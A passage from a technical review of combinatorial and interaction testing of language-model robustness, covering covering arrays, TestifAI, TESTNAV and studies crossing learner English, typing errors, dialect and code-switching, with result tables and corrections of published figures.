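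Cody and colleagues have some evidence that pairs matter in learned models, though it concerns images. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by four features. At a rotation of 45 degrees, accuracy was 49% on images whose pairs of features had all occurred among the upright digits, and 18% on images with at least one new pair. When they left out the one feature that reflected rotation, coverage was no longer related to accuracy. The usefulness of a covering array for text likewise depends on which factors and levels the tester lists.

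### Finding out which combination is to blame

In the nine-row array, all six pairs in row 8 occur only in that row, so if it fails, any of them could be the cause. A locating array for a single faulty pair avoids this ambiguity by ensuring that no two pairs occur in exactly the same set of rows. If only one pair is at fault, the set of failing rows identifies it.

A detecting array has the stronger property that, for any faulty pair and any non-faulty pair, some row includes the non-faulty pair but not the faulty one. That row passes, so the tester can rule out the non-faulty pair as a cause of failure. This helps when there are more faulty pairs than the tester assumed, because a faulty pair never occurs in a passing row and the tester therefore never rules it out by mistake.

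Jin and colleagues show how many tests this takes for an online shop with 72 combinations of price, address, delivery and payment. Their covering array for pairs has 13 rows, their locating array 19 and their detecting array 24. In the running example, the 27-row array that covers every three-way combination once is also a detecting array for one faulty pair. Each pair occurs in three rows, once with each level of every other factor, so any other pair appears in at most one of those three rows.

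Random answers can lead the tester to the wrong pair. Dougherty and colleagues therefore require the sets of rows for different combinations to differ by at least a chosen number of rows, so that a single chance result doesn't change the diagnosis. They also explain why most work assumes only one faulty interaction. With 20 factors at three levels there are 1,710 pairs of levels, and a design that must locate two faulty pairs at once involves more than a trillion comparisons. Assuming only one faulty interaction is hard to defend for a language model, but it is more plausible when the tester applies the array to one question at a time.

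### Ruling out impossible combinations

Some combinations are impossible, such as same-day delivery to an international address in the online shop of Jin and colleagues. A constrained covering array contains only valid rows, so it has to cover only the valid pairs. For the shop, the constraints reduce the array from 13 rows to 12.

Text has constraints of its own. A tester can't misspell a dialect that has no standard spelling, and can't contract "do not" to "don't" in a sentence that doesn't contain it. Deleting the invalid rows of an existing array is not enough, because they also contain valid pairs. Suppose the developer decides that heavy dialect with several misspellings is unreadable. Row 7 contains that combination, but it is also the only row that covers five other pairs, such as heavy dialect with missing punctuation. Two new rows restore them:

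| Dialect | Code-switching | Misspellings | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | none | one | missing |
| light | none | several | missing |

The constraint therefore raises the number of conditions from nine to ten.

### A trial on the order of answer options

Few researchers have tried covering arrays on language models. Wan and Wang compared them with other test orders for questions about images. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied a related design, the sequence covering array, to the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. In this design, any three options appear in every possible order, though not necessarily next to each other. Four options have 24 possible orders, but six are enough: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB. Each contains four ordered triples, and together they contain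 all 24 possible triples exactly once.

The team took questions from eight subjects in MMLU and gave each one to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in its original order and in the six new ones. A question failed if the model changed its original answer in any of the six new orders, whether or not the answer was right. In marketing, the model answered 88% of the original questions correctly, and 21% of the questions failed. The failure rate was 50% in philosophy and 98% in algebra.

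For four subjects, the team also ran all 24 orders. The six orders found 78% of the questions that the full set found in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science, 90% in business ethics and 100% in algebra. The algebra result means little because the model got only 21% of the original questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guesses will change its answer almost every time, and any set of orders will reveal that.

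A 90% detection rate also overstates how much someone can rely on the questions that passed. In business ethics, the six orders flagged 63 of 100 questions and the full set flagged 70. If the 63 are among the 70, then seven of the 37 questions that passed the six orders, or 19%, failed under some other order. This is the residual failure, the share of inputs that pass a reduced test suite but fail under some combination it left out.

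Some of these extra failures may be noise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that the model didn't always give the same answer to the same order, and an answer is more likely to change by chance somewhere in 23 reordered questions than in six. They suggest that test suites for language models include each combination several times.

The study tests the order of options, not linguistic variation, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old. Its detection rates therefore don't show how many failures a covering array would find with dialect and code-switching on a current model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Garn and colleagues that is more relevant to linguistic variation. It treated each word of a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as levels, and combined them pairwise, but every factor was still the same kind of variation.

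### TestifAI: predicting the combinations that nobody ran

With TestifAI, Arif and colleagues take a different approach. They run all the small combinations and train a second model to predict the results of the large ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. The tester chooses the perturbations and their levels. With three perturbations at six levels (0 for "absent" and 1 to 5 for rising strength), there are 216 conditions: one clean, 15 with one perturbation, 75 with two and 125 with all three.
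2. TestifAI runs the 91 conditions with at most two perturbations and records whether the model under test answers each input correctly. To save effort, it can process the inputs in batches of 100 and stop once the accuracy has settled.
3. It trains a random forest on these records. This is a collection of decision trees, here 100 of them, each of which sorts the records by questions such as "more than two typos?" and calculates the share of correct answers in each resulting group. The only inputs to the forest are the levels of the perturbations, not the text.
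4. The forest predicts the accuracy for the 125 remaining conditions. The tester can then ask for the average accuracy over any region, such as all conditions with more than two typos and exactly one synonym.

The forest is meant for perturbations that interact. If they act independently, a tester can multiply the accuracies instead. In the running example, step 2 would require 33 conditions (one clean, eight single and 24 pairs), leaving 48 of the 81 to predict.

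Arif and colleagues tested the method on four image tasks and one language task. Across all five, over 90% of the predictions were within 10 points of the measured accuracy. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because it includes the 91 conditions in the training data. The forest had not been trained on any of the 27 conditions in which all three perturbations had strength 3 or more, so they are a stricter test. Across the five tasks, the largest error in the predicted average accuracy for that group was 10.9 points.

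The language task used RoBERTa and 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora. The model had to decide whether the two questions in each pair meant the same, and it was right on 91.2% of the clean pairs. The perturbations were synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation changes, each applied with one to five edits. The main experiment left out punctuation changes. Testing every combination of the other three would take 216,000 model answers, while testing combinations of at most two takes 91,000, or 58% fewer. Early stopping reduced the number further on the image tasks but not on this one.

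Prediction errors were lower for the Quora task than for image tasks that used ten times as many inputs per condition. Arif and colleagues attribute such differences to how regularly a model responds to combined perturbations, and note that some perturbations may have little or no effect. That possibility weakens the result as evidence about language in general. If contracting "do not" to "don't" has almost no effect, its effect in combination with typos is easy to predict. The study did not include dialect grammar or code-switching, to which models might respond much less regularly.

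All four perturbations together give 1,296 conditions, of which only 171 have at most two perturbations. Average prediction errors were similar to those for a set of three perturbations. For both sets, training on the small combinations first gave lower errors than training on the same number of randomly chosen conditions. Adding some three-way results improved the predictions, and Arif and colleagues recommend using a small share of the tests for three-way combinations if a tester suspects interactions that don't appear in pairs.

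The forest's predictions are averages of results in its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one recorded there. If three perturbations together lower accuracy far more than any pair does, the forest will overestimate it. The forest also predicts accuracy only for a whole condition, so for three or more perturbations the method estimates how many questions will fail but not which ones. A tester can find two-way interaction failures directly in the records from step 2, provided that the edits match across conditions.

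### TESTNAV: searching for damaging but faithful inputs

A tester may only need to find the conditions that reduce accuracy the most, rather than measure accuracy under every condition. But the worst results often come from inputs so garbled that a failure is no surprise. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each condition on how much accuracy the model loses and on fidelity, its term for how closely the perturbed inputs resemble the originals.

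One condition dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Suppose condition X lowers accuracy by 10 points at a fidelity of 0.9, Y lowers it by 8 points at 0.85, and Z lowers it by 20 points at 0.6. X dominates Y because it lowers accuracy more and has higher fidelity. Neither X nor Z dominates the other. The search tries to find the Pareto front, which is the set of conditions that no other condition dominates.

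TESTNAV uses NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 110 random conditions and runs the model on each. It then creates new conditions by mixing the levels of existing ones and changing some levels at random, and runs the model on those it hasn't tried. It keeps the best 110 of the old and new conditions, ranked first by dominance. Among conditions of equal rank, it picks those that lie far from the others on the two measures, to avoid collecting many near-copies of one result. It repeats this until the budget runs out.

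Arif and colleagues tried TESTNAV on text with the same RoBERTa model, 1,000 Quora pairs and four perturbations as in TestifAI. They also tried it on one image task and two sets of programming problems. For text and code, they measured fidelity with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, and BERT-F1, which compares the numerical representations that a language model assigns to the words. They first ran all 1,296 conditions of each task to find the true front. For Quora with chrF, the front contained 13 conditions, of which two had a single perturbation, seven had two, and four had three or four, so testing only single perturbations would have missed 11 of the 13.

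To compare search methods, the team calculated the average share of the front that each had found over the whole course of the search. A method that found everything at once would score close to 1, and random search scores about 0.5. These are the results on Quora:

| Search method | Fidelity by chrF | Fidelity by BERT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TESTNAV | 0.646 | 0.651 |
| Genetic algorithm with one combined score | 0.693 | 0.707 |
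| Greedy search with one combined score | 0.638 | 0.782 |
| Random search | 0.526 | 0.514 |

The two rival methods use a single score, the smaller of the accuracy loss and the fidelity after both are scaled from 0 to 1. The genetic algorithm beat TESTNAV on both measures, and greedy search, which keeps moving to the best neighbouring condition, clearly beat it on one. TESTNAV came first in only one of four comparisons on the programming problems, but led on both measures for images. Arif and colleagues conclude that TESTNAV helps when the front is broad, but greedy search did better on the set of programming problems with the largest front in the study, which had 30 conditions. They also tuned TESTNAV's settings on the same four tasks, so its scores may be somewhat optimistic.

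The savings are also modest. Where TESTNAV found the complete front, it had to run between 35.8% and 89.3% of the 1,296 conditions, or roughly 460 to 1,160. The case for searching on two measures is therefore weak for text, and a tester could start with the simpler greedy search.

None of these searches specifically targets interactions. A condition can reach the front because one strong perturbation causes the entire drop in accuracy, so a tester still has to run the condition's parts separately on the same inputs to find interaction failures. The fidelity measure also affects which variations the search favours. ChrF would give a Hindi question in Latin letters a score near zero against the original in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, although a Hindi speaker could read both. The search would therefore treat transliteration as a severe change to the text and keep such a condition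 only if the model's accuracy fell very far.

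## What happens when second-language English and typing errors occur together?

With only two factors, it is practical to test every combination. In their April 2026 study, Liu and colleagues crossed nine versions of English (the standard and eight second-language versions) with four levels of typing errors (none and three rates). Of the 36 resulting conditions, 24 combine the two variations. They tested four models on six benchmarks under all 36 conditions, so each model has 24 values of δ on each benchmark.

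The team accessed DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2 over the internet. The other two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, are small enough to run locally. The team chose these because the largest open models would have cost about ten times as much.

Three of the benchmarks have fixed answers: MMLU, GSM8K (multi-step school arithmetic problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text). The other three are open-ended. In MT-Bench, the model has a multi-turn conversation and a judge rates its replies. IFEval uses fixed rules to check whether a reply follows the instructions in the prompt. AlpacaFarm measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference answer, counting ties as half.

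### Rewriting the questions, then mistyping them

The second-language English comes from a tool introduced in *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The tool rewrites standard questions to reflect a writer's level of English and first language. The levels follow a European scale from A (basic) to C (proficient). To imitate level A, the tool uses a catalogue of 1,222 grammatical features to remove constructions that learners master only at B or C. Liu and colleagues used only level A, partly to make the losses as large as possible.

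Lee and colleagues ran a grammar checker over learners' essays and looked for errors with a statistically significant link to one first language among writers at the same level of English. They found about ten such errors per language and level. Two of their three essay collections didn't record the writer's level, so they used GPT-4o mini to estimate it. On a separate test set, the model chose the correct level out of three 77.3% of the time.

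The rewriting starts with a language model replacing difficult words until at most 15% of the words are above the target level. The tool drops questions that it can't simplify enough, such as some on professional law. The model then goes through the grammatical features in random order and applies those that fit the question. After each edit, a second model checks whether the meaning has changed, and the tool discards the edit if it has. Questions in the three benchmarks with fixed answers received 2.4 to 2.6 features on average. In one example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" loses its plural and then its small connecting words, becoming "Joe has twice many car Robert".

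The typing errors come from MulTypo, the generator introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. It multiplies the number of words by the chosen rate and rounds the result to get the number of errors. "How many miles did Lynn run?" has six words, so it gets one error at a rate of 0.1, two at 0.4 and four at 0.7. MulTypo picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter one. It can pick the same word again, but each pick halves the chance of another.

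Each error MulTypo introduces replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, inserts an extra letter, deletes a letter or swaps two letters typed with different hands. MulTypo leaves numbers alone, including number words such as "three" and "hundred". This preserves the content of an arithmetic problem but makes the test milder than one with real typing errors, since people mistype numbers too.

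Liu and colleagues rewrote the English first and then added the typing errors. This order makes sense because a language model rewriting mistyped text would probably correct some of the errors. But the same error rate can produce different numbers of errors if the rewrite changes a sentence's length. The standard sentence about Joe has eight words and the rewritten one has six, so a rate of 0.7 would give them six and four errors respectively. The combined condition may therefore contain fewer errors than the typing-error test, which would make the interaction look more subadditive. The opposite happens when the tool replaces a hard word with a longer phrase.

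### Results by benchmark

The table shows the mean δ over the 24 combined conditions. A positive value means that the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses. Values are in percentage points, except for MT-Bench, where they are points on the judge's rating scale. The models' clean scores on that scale ranged from 3.5 to 4.4.

| Benchmark | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
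|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.0 (published as 10.8) | 1.3 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | 0.1 on average over all four models | | | |
| HellaSwag | small and positive for all four models | | | |
| MT-Bench (rating points) | −0.208 | −0.149 | 0.123 | −0.028 |
| IFEval | 8.4 | −6.3 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| AlpacaFarm | −5.1 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −1.1 |

Liu and colleagues report a mean of about 0.108 (10.8 points) for ChatGPT on MMLU and describe the model as strongly subadditive, but that mean needs correcting. The mean calculated from their own accuracy figures is almost exactly zero, with individual values ranging from −1.3 to 1.4 points overall and from −0.5 to 1.4 points at the highest error rate.

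A δ of 10.8 points is impossible with these accuracies. δ is the loss from typing errors in standard English minus the loss in second-language English. ChatGPT lost at most 4.9 points to typing errors in standard English, so its δ could exceed 4.9 only if typing errors raised its accuracy in second-language English, but they lowered it in all 24 cases. Calculating δ from the accuracies reproduces the published means for the other three models, so the mistake probably affects only this number.

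### Questions with fixed answers

These are the average losses on MMLU at the highest error rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Second-language English | Typing errors | Both | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 19.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 21.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 6.6 | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.7 | 19.1 | 27.0 | 12.8 |

For the first three models, the combined loss is within two points of the sum of the separate losses. LLaMA is the exception, which Liu and colleagues attribute to saturation, the levelling-off of losses described earlier.

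All 24 of LLaMA's δ values use the same clean score, so an error in that score would shift them all by the same amount. The clean score is 69.2%, identical to Qwen's. At the lowest error rate, LLaMA falls to 58.7%, a loss of 10.5 points, while the other three models lose between 0.6 and 2.0. In second-language English, LLaMA loses only 0.5 to 1.3 points at the same error rate. LLaMA may be that sensitive to a few typing errors in otherwise standard text, or someone may have copied Qwen's score by mistake. If the true clean score were 60%, LLaMA's mean δ would be 2.0 points instead of 11.2.

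Comparing the lowest error rate with the highest avoids the doubtful score. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers LLaMA's score by 8.6 points in standard English and by an average of 5.4 in second-language English. Its losses do level off when the two are combined, but this comparison supports an interaction of only about 3 points.

On GSM8K, the combined loss is on average close to the sum of the separate losses (mean δ of 0.1 points), but δ varies widely across conditions, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Second-language English lowered every model's score by about 19 to 22 points. Typing errors at the highest rate lowered the strongest models' scores by 5 to 7 points and the weaker models' scores by 18 to 19. The weaker models' separate losses therefore add up to at least 37 points, but no model's combined loss exceeded about 33. Their δ was at least 4 points at that rate, so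 δ must have been negative in other conditions for the mean to be close to zero. A developer who relied on the mean would overestimate a weak model's combined loss at the highest rate of typing errors.

Results vary least between models on HellaSwag. Second-language English lowered scores by 10 to 12 points and typing errors by about 3, while the combined loss ranged from 13 points for the French version to 16 for the Arabic and Spanish versions. Because typing errors alone lowered scores so little, δ could hardly exceed 3 points.

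### Open-ended tasks

The interactions vary much more on the open-ended benchmarks. These are the separate losses, again with typing errors at the highest rate:

| Model | MT-Bench: second-language English | MT-Bench: typing errors | IFEval: second-language English | IFEval: typing errors | AlpacaFarm: second-language English | AlpacaFarm: typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0.470 | 0.224 | 14.1 | 25.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
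| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.190 | 0.241 | 0.6 | 19.2 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.292 | 0.519 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.299 | 0.468 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 11.5 |

DeepSeek's result on IFEval is the best example of a problem that separate tests would miss. Second-language English alone lowered its score by only 0.6 points, so a developer who tested it separately would conclude that it does no harm. But typing errors lowered the score by an average of 6.3 points more in second-language English than in standard English (mean δ = −6.3). On AlpacaFarm, typing errors alone lowered ChatGPT's score by less than one point even at the highest rate, but they lowered it by 5.1 points more, averaged over all rates, when the prompt was also in second-language English.

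The choice of rule doesn't explain either result. When one of the two losses is close to zero, the additive, multiplicative and log-odds rules give nearly the same prediction. At the highest error rate, their predictions range from 54.7% to 55.1% for DeepSeek on IFEval, and from 84.5% to 85.1% for ChatGPT on AlpacaFarm.

Qwen's result on IFEval is harder to believe. Its mean δ of 9.8 points is larger than the 6.5 points it lost to second-language English alone. This implies that Qwen scored an average of 3.3 points higher on mistyped instructions in second-language English than on mistyped instructions in standard English. Liu and colleagues write that combining the variations consistently caused larger losses than either one alone, but this can't be true for Qwen on IFEval if the published δ is correct.

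On MT-Bench, ChatGPT's δ of −0.208 is about a fifth of a rating point, or 5% of its clean score. Because this δ is in rating points rather than percentage points, it does not mean that the interaction is four times as large as the one on AlpacaFarm. The combined loss was larger than the sum of the separate losses for ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but smaller for Qwen.

The published averages over all four models contain further discrepancies. Each model has the same number of conditions, so the overall mean should equal the average of the four model means:

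| Benchmark | Published overall mean δ | Average of the four model means |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (rating points) | −0.028 | −0.066 |
| IFEval | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| AlpacaFarm | −1.8 | −2.4 |

The published mean for MT-Bench is identical to LLaMA's individual value, so it may be another copying error. The ratings for helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity support the larger figure. At the highest error rate, their average loss was 0.76 points when the two variations were combined, compared with 0.68 for the sum of the separate losses. The combination was therefore superadditive on average on MT-Bench, although Liu and colleagues call the average "seemingly additive". None of these corrections changes the sign of an overall mean.

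### Comparison with the separate studies

Second-language English lowered scores on questions with fixed answers by about as much as in earlier results. Lee and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same kind of rewritten questions. On average over ten first languages, level A English lowered their models' MMLU scores by 12.8 to 18.8 points, compared with 12.8 to 20.7 in the newer study. It lowered GSM8K scores by 15.7 to 21.4 points, compared with 19 to 22.

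The losses on GSM8K are oddly similar for models of such different strength. In the Arabic version, three of the strongest models in Lee and colleagues' study fell from about 96% to between 70.2% and 70.8%. One possible reason is that the rewriting made some problems unanswerable for any model. Typing errors can't lower accuracy any further on those problems, which would also raise δ and make the two variations look subadditive.

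The differences between first languages are similar in the two studies, but they don't fit the explanation that Lee and colleagues suggest, which is that models do better with the English of people whose first language is close to English or well represented in training data. French, Spanish and Portuguese are all in the closest group in the ranking they use. Yet on GSM8K, the open model Qwen2.5-72B scored 85.0% when the questions imitated French speakers' English, 70.4% for Portuguese speakers and 69.7% for Spanish speakers, which is barely above the 68.6% for Arabic speakers. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap when they added typing errors at the highest rate, as scores fell by about 24 points for French and 36 for Spanish. The particular errors that the tool inserts for each language may matter more than how close the language is to English.

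On IFEval, Level A English lowered the scores of the four models that Lee and colleagues tested by 16.8 to 33.8 points, but in the later study it lowered DeepSeek's score by only 0.6 points and ChatGPT's by 14.1. The studies used different models, different sets of first languages and perhaps different scoring, so the reason for the difference is unclear. DeepSeek's large interaction depends on its unusually small loss of 0.6 points. If second-language English alone had lowered DeepSeek's score by 7 points and the combined scores had stayed the same, its δ would have been close to zero.

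*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, an earlier and larger study of typing errors, tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in up to 12 languages. An error rate of 0.1 in English lowered the average score by 5.6% of its clean value for Qwen and 3.0% for OLMo, and raised it by 2.0% for Gemma. On MMLU in the newer study, the same rate lowered the scores of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen by between 0.9% and 2.4% of their clean values, and LLaMA's by 15.2%. LLaMA's larger drop is a further reason to doubt its clean score, though the earlier study did not test LLaMA.

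In both studies, typing errors lowered scores on arithmetic more than on most other tasks with fixed answers, and stronger models generally lost less. At an error rate of 0.1, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores, but neither this training nor adding more worked examples to the prompt made them more resistant to typing errors.

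The 18-model study added errors only to the questions, not to the task instructions. IFEval prompts are themselves instructions, so this separation isn't possible, and a typing error can fall in a word that states a requirement. This may be why typing errors lowered all four models' IFEval scores more than second-language English did.

### Limits of the design

The standard deviations that Liu and colleagues report measure how much δ varies across first languages and error rates, not the uncertainty from testing a limited number of prompts. On a benchmark of 500 prompts, a clean score of about 75% has a standard error of 1.9 points. Because all 24 values of δ are calculated from that same score, averaging them doesn't reduce this error. A small standard deviation can therefore make an interaction look more certain than it is.

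Liu and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes answers vary from run to run. This setting is a reasonable way to imitate normal use, but the team describes no repeated runs that would show how much of an interaction is random. Most of this noise averages out over thousands of questions. It matters more for small interactions on small benchmarks, such as the −0.8 and −1.1 points for DeepSeek and LLaMA on AlpacaFarm.

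Much of the evidence for superadditive effects depends on GPT-4o's ratings. Of the eight negative means in the table of results, some of which are close to zero, seven come from MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4o assessed the replies. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether GPT-4o was given the clean prompt or the altered one. If it was given the altered one, it may have misinterpreted the request, and a low rating could reflect its mistake instead of the tested model's. The eighth mean, DeepSeek's result on IFEval, avoids this problem because fixed rules determine the score.

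The study also tests only level A English, the lowest of the three levels, so the results may not hold for the many people who write English at an intermediate level. Lee and colleagues found smaller losses at level B on four of their six original benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. MulTypo imitates typing on a physical keyboard, so it doesn't cover autocorrect or the different errors people make on phones. Liu and colleagues tried only one rewriting tool and one error generator, and others could change both the separate losses and the interactions.

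Finally, the published results are averages, not results for each question, so they can't be used to count interaction failures, even for ChatGPT on MMLU, where the losses add up almost perfectly.

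## What is known about dialect, code-switching and spelling in combination?

Dialect, code-switching and misspelling can be combined in three pairs. Six studies from 2024 to 2026 are relevant to these pairs, but none of the teams ran the four conditions needed to calculate δ for any pair, or the eight needed to cross all three variations. Two teams compared dialect and typing errors side by side, and one tested code-switched questions in two scripts. The other three tested a single variation or text that already contained several.

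### Dialect and spelling

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDial, a set of 1,216 prompts, each written in both standard English and African American English. Thirteen speakers of the dialect rewrote the prompts from seven existing benchmarks. Other speakers checked that the wording sounded natural, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that the numbers and conditions were unchanged. In one arithmetic problem, "How much money is John missing" became "How much money John be missin'".

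The team tested 13 models in late 2024. These are the average shares of prompts that the models answered correctly, without any instruction to reason step by step:

| Task | Standard English | African American English | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 63.2% | 56.3% | 6.9 |
| Arithmetic | 76.8% | 70.6% | 6.2 |
| Logic | 62.2% | 56.4% | 5.8 |
| Planning | 30.2% | 21.2% | 9.0 |
| All | 59.7% | 52.9% | 6.8 |

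(The published summary swaps the headings for arithmetic and logic, as the detailed results show.)

The losses behind these averages were very uneven. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, mostly because of one task. In the 240 planning problems, the model has to work out the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps, some of which depend on others. GPT-4o's score on these problems fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, which accounts for about 113 of its net loss of 141 correct answers. Telling it to reason step by step reduced the planning loss to 10 points. OpenAI's o1, which reasons step by step without being told to, lost only 2.6 points over the whole set. All these models are now old, and current ones may lose less.

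Some of the failures probably come from misread instructions and have little to do with reasoning. The programming prompts tell the model what to call its function, and Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o could read "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark instead of an instruction about the name. Code with the wrong function name can fail the automatic tests even if it is otherwise correct.

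ReDial's dialect condition also contains more than dialect grammar. One prompt includes "John be missin'", which has a dialect verb form and a phonetic spelling, and "tehn", an ordinary typing error for "then". Lin and colleagues found that the five tokens that best distinguish the dialect and standard versions were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". The apostrophe often marks a dropped letter, and "in" and "gon" may be fragments of words such as "missin'" and "gon'", so spelling is one of the clearest differences between the versions. The 6.8-point loss is therefore the joint effect of grammar, spelling, vocabulary and phrasing.

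Dialect grammar can lower accuracy even without dialect spelling. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 2,850 MMLU questions using 11 grammatical features of African American English, and excluded phonetic spellings such as "dat" for "that". Averaged over seven models, accuracy fell by 7.3 points on science and technology questions, 11.0 on social science and 10.3 on the humanities, but only 3.8 on a separate set of logical reasoning questions. Subtracting these losses from ReDial's would not isolate the effect of spelling, because the two teams used different questions and mostly different models.

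Lin and colleagues tested grammar more or less separately on their own questions. They used rules to insert dialect features into the standard prompts at five densities, from none to the maximum, and ran five models on the results. Performance losses generally grew as the features became denser. Denser prompts contain more dialect features at once, so the experiment tests combined variation within a dialect. It doesn't show whether the features interact, because the team didn't measure the loss from each feature alone.

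Even at the highest density, four of the five models lost much less performance than they did on the human-written prompts. (Phi-3-Mini, the smallest of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, lost more.) Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to conversational norms that the rules don't capture, such as saying "wrap it up" for "encode the answer". That is plausible, but spelling, or an interaction between spelling and grammar, could also explain part of the difference. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would need a version with standard grammar and dialect spelling, such as "How much money is John missin'?"

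### Dialect compared with typing errors

Lin and colleagues also tested whether dialect is hard for models only because it is unfamiliar. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between each time it predicts the next one. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, average perplexity was 9.4 on the standard prompts and 17.5 on the dialect ones. The team added errors to the standard prompts in stages until their perplexity exceeded that of the dialect version, and recorded the score at each stage.

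At similar perplexity, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium scored lower on dialect than on text with errors, but Phi-3-Mini didn't. The errors included deleted and replaced words as well as letters, so some may have removed information needed for the task. That would make the text harder than text with ordinary typos, which would strengthen the finding that the two larger models' losses on dialect are not just a response to unusual strings of letters.

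But the comparison can't show what happens when a dialect speaker makes a typing error. If typing errors alone had lowered ReDial's average from 59.7% to 56.0%, adding that loss to the loss from dialect would predict 49.2% for dialect with errors. An actual score of 52% would make the combination subadditive (δ = 2.8 points), while 40% would make it strongly superadditive (δ = −9.2). Either score would be consistent with Lin and colleagues' results, because they didn't test misspelled dialect. The missing score is hard to guess, since δ was positive for some models and tasks and negative for others in the experiment with learners' English and typing errors.

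Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, made a similar comparison but measured prejudice instead of accuracy. They took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German, and paired each with a standard German translation. They presented the two versions to a model as the work of different writers, and the model assigned each of ten adjectives to one writer. The bias score is 1 if the model always gives the dialect writer the adjectives that match the stereotype, such as "sloppy" or "illiterate", 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if the model always does the opposite.

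To compare dialect with errors, the team replaced the dialect passage with a damaged copy of the standard one. They altered each word with a probability of 50%, by changing a letter or by deleting, replacing or inserting a word. For five of the six traits, all except friendliness, every model was more biased against the dialect than against the damaged text. The difference was statistically significant for all the models on carelessness and rural background, and for most of them on the other traits.

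This result depends on the choice of 50%. Bui and colleagues didn't match the two kinds of text on perplexity or any other measure, so heavier damage might have produced as much bias as the dialect did. They also found better evidence that the models don't treat dialect merely as faulty text. The bias was usually stronger when they only told the model that a writer "writes in Alemannic German dialect" than when they gave it text in the dialect.

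These scores don't show whether a Bavarian writer who also makes typing errors would seem more careless than one who doesn't. This would be hard to test with the same score, because some models are already close to the maximum. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 0.99 on carelessness for dialect alone. Typing errors could add at most 0.01, so the combination would look subadditive however the model judged the errors.

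### Code-switching and script

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* is the closest of the six to a factorial experiment. Its benchmark, CodeMixQA, starts with 1,000 short factual questions in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rewrote each question as a mixture of English and one of 12 other languages. For Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, it also produced a version in Latin letters.

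Each score below is an average over the four languages and four methods of mixing:

| Model | English | Mixed, original script | Mixed, Latin letters | Change with Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 36.1 | 36.2 | +0.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.3 | 22.8 | 20.1 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.7 | 21.3 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.3 | 17.1 | 13.3 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5 | 16.9 | 17.8 | +0.9 |
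| Gemma 3 27B | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.5 | +0.6 |

The paper reports no clear pattern in favour of either script, which is true of the 11 models as a group, since six scored higher with Latin letters and five scored lower. But OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which anyone can run, lost far more than the others. GPT-OSS 20B fell from 19.2 to 11.7 on Marathi and from 17.7 to 11.8 on Bengali, although it gained slightly on Urdu. A developer who tested only the original script would overestimate how well this model serves people who type Marathi in Latin letters. Changes of a point or less mean little with 1,000 questions, and the weakest models couldn't lose many points because they answered fewer than 10% of the English questions correctly.

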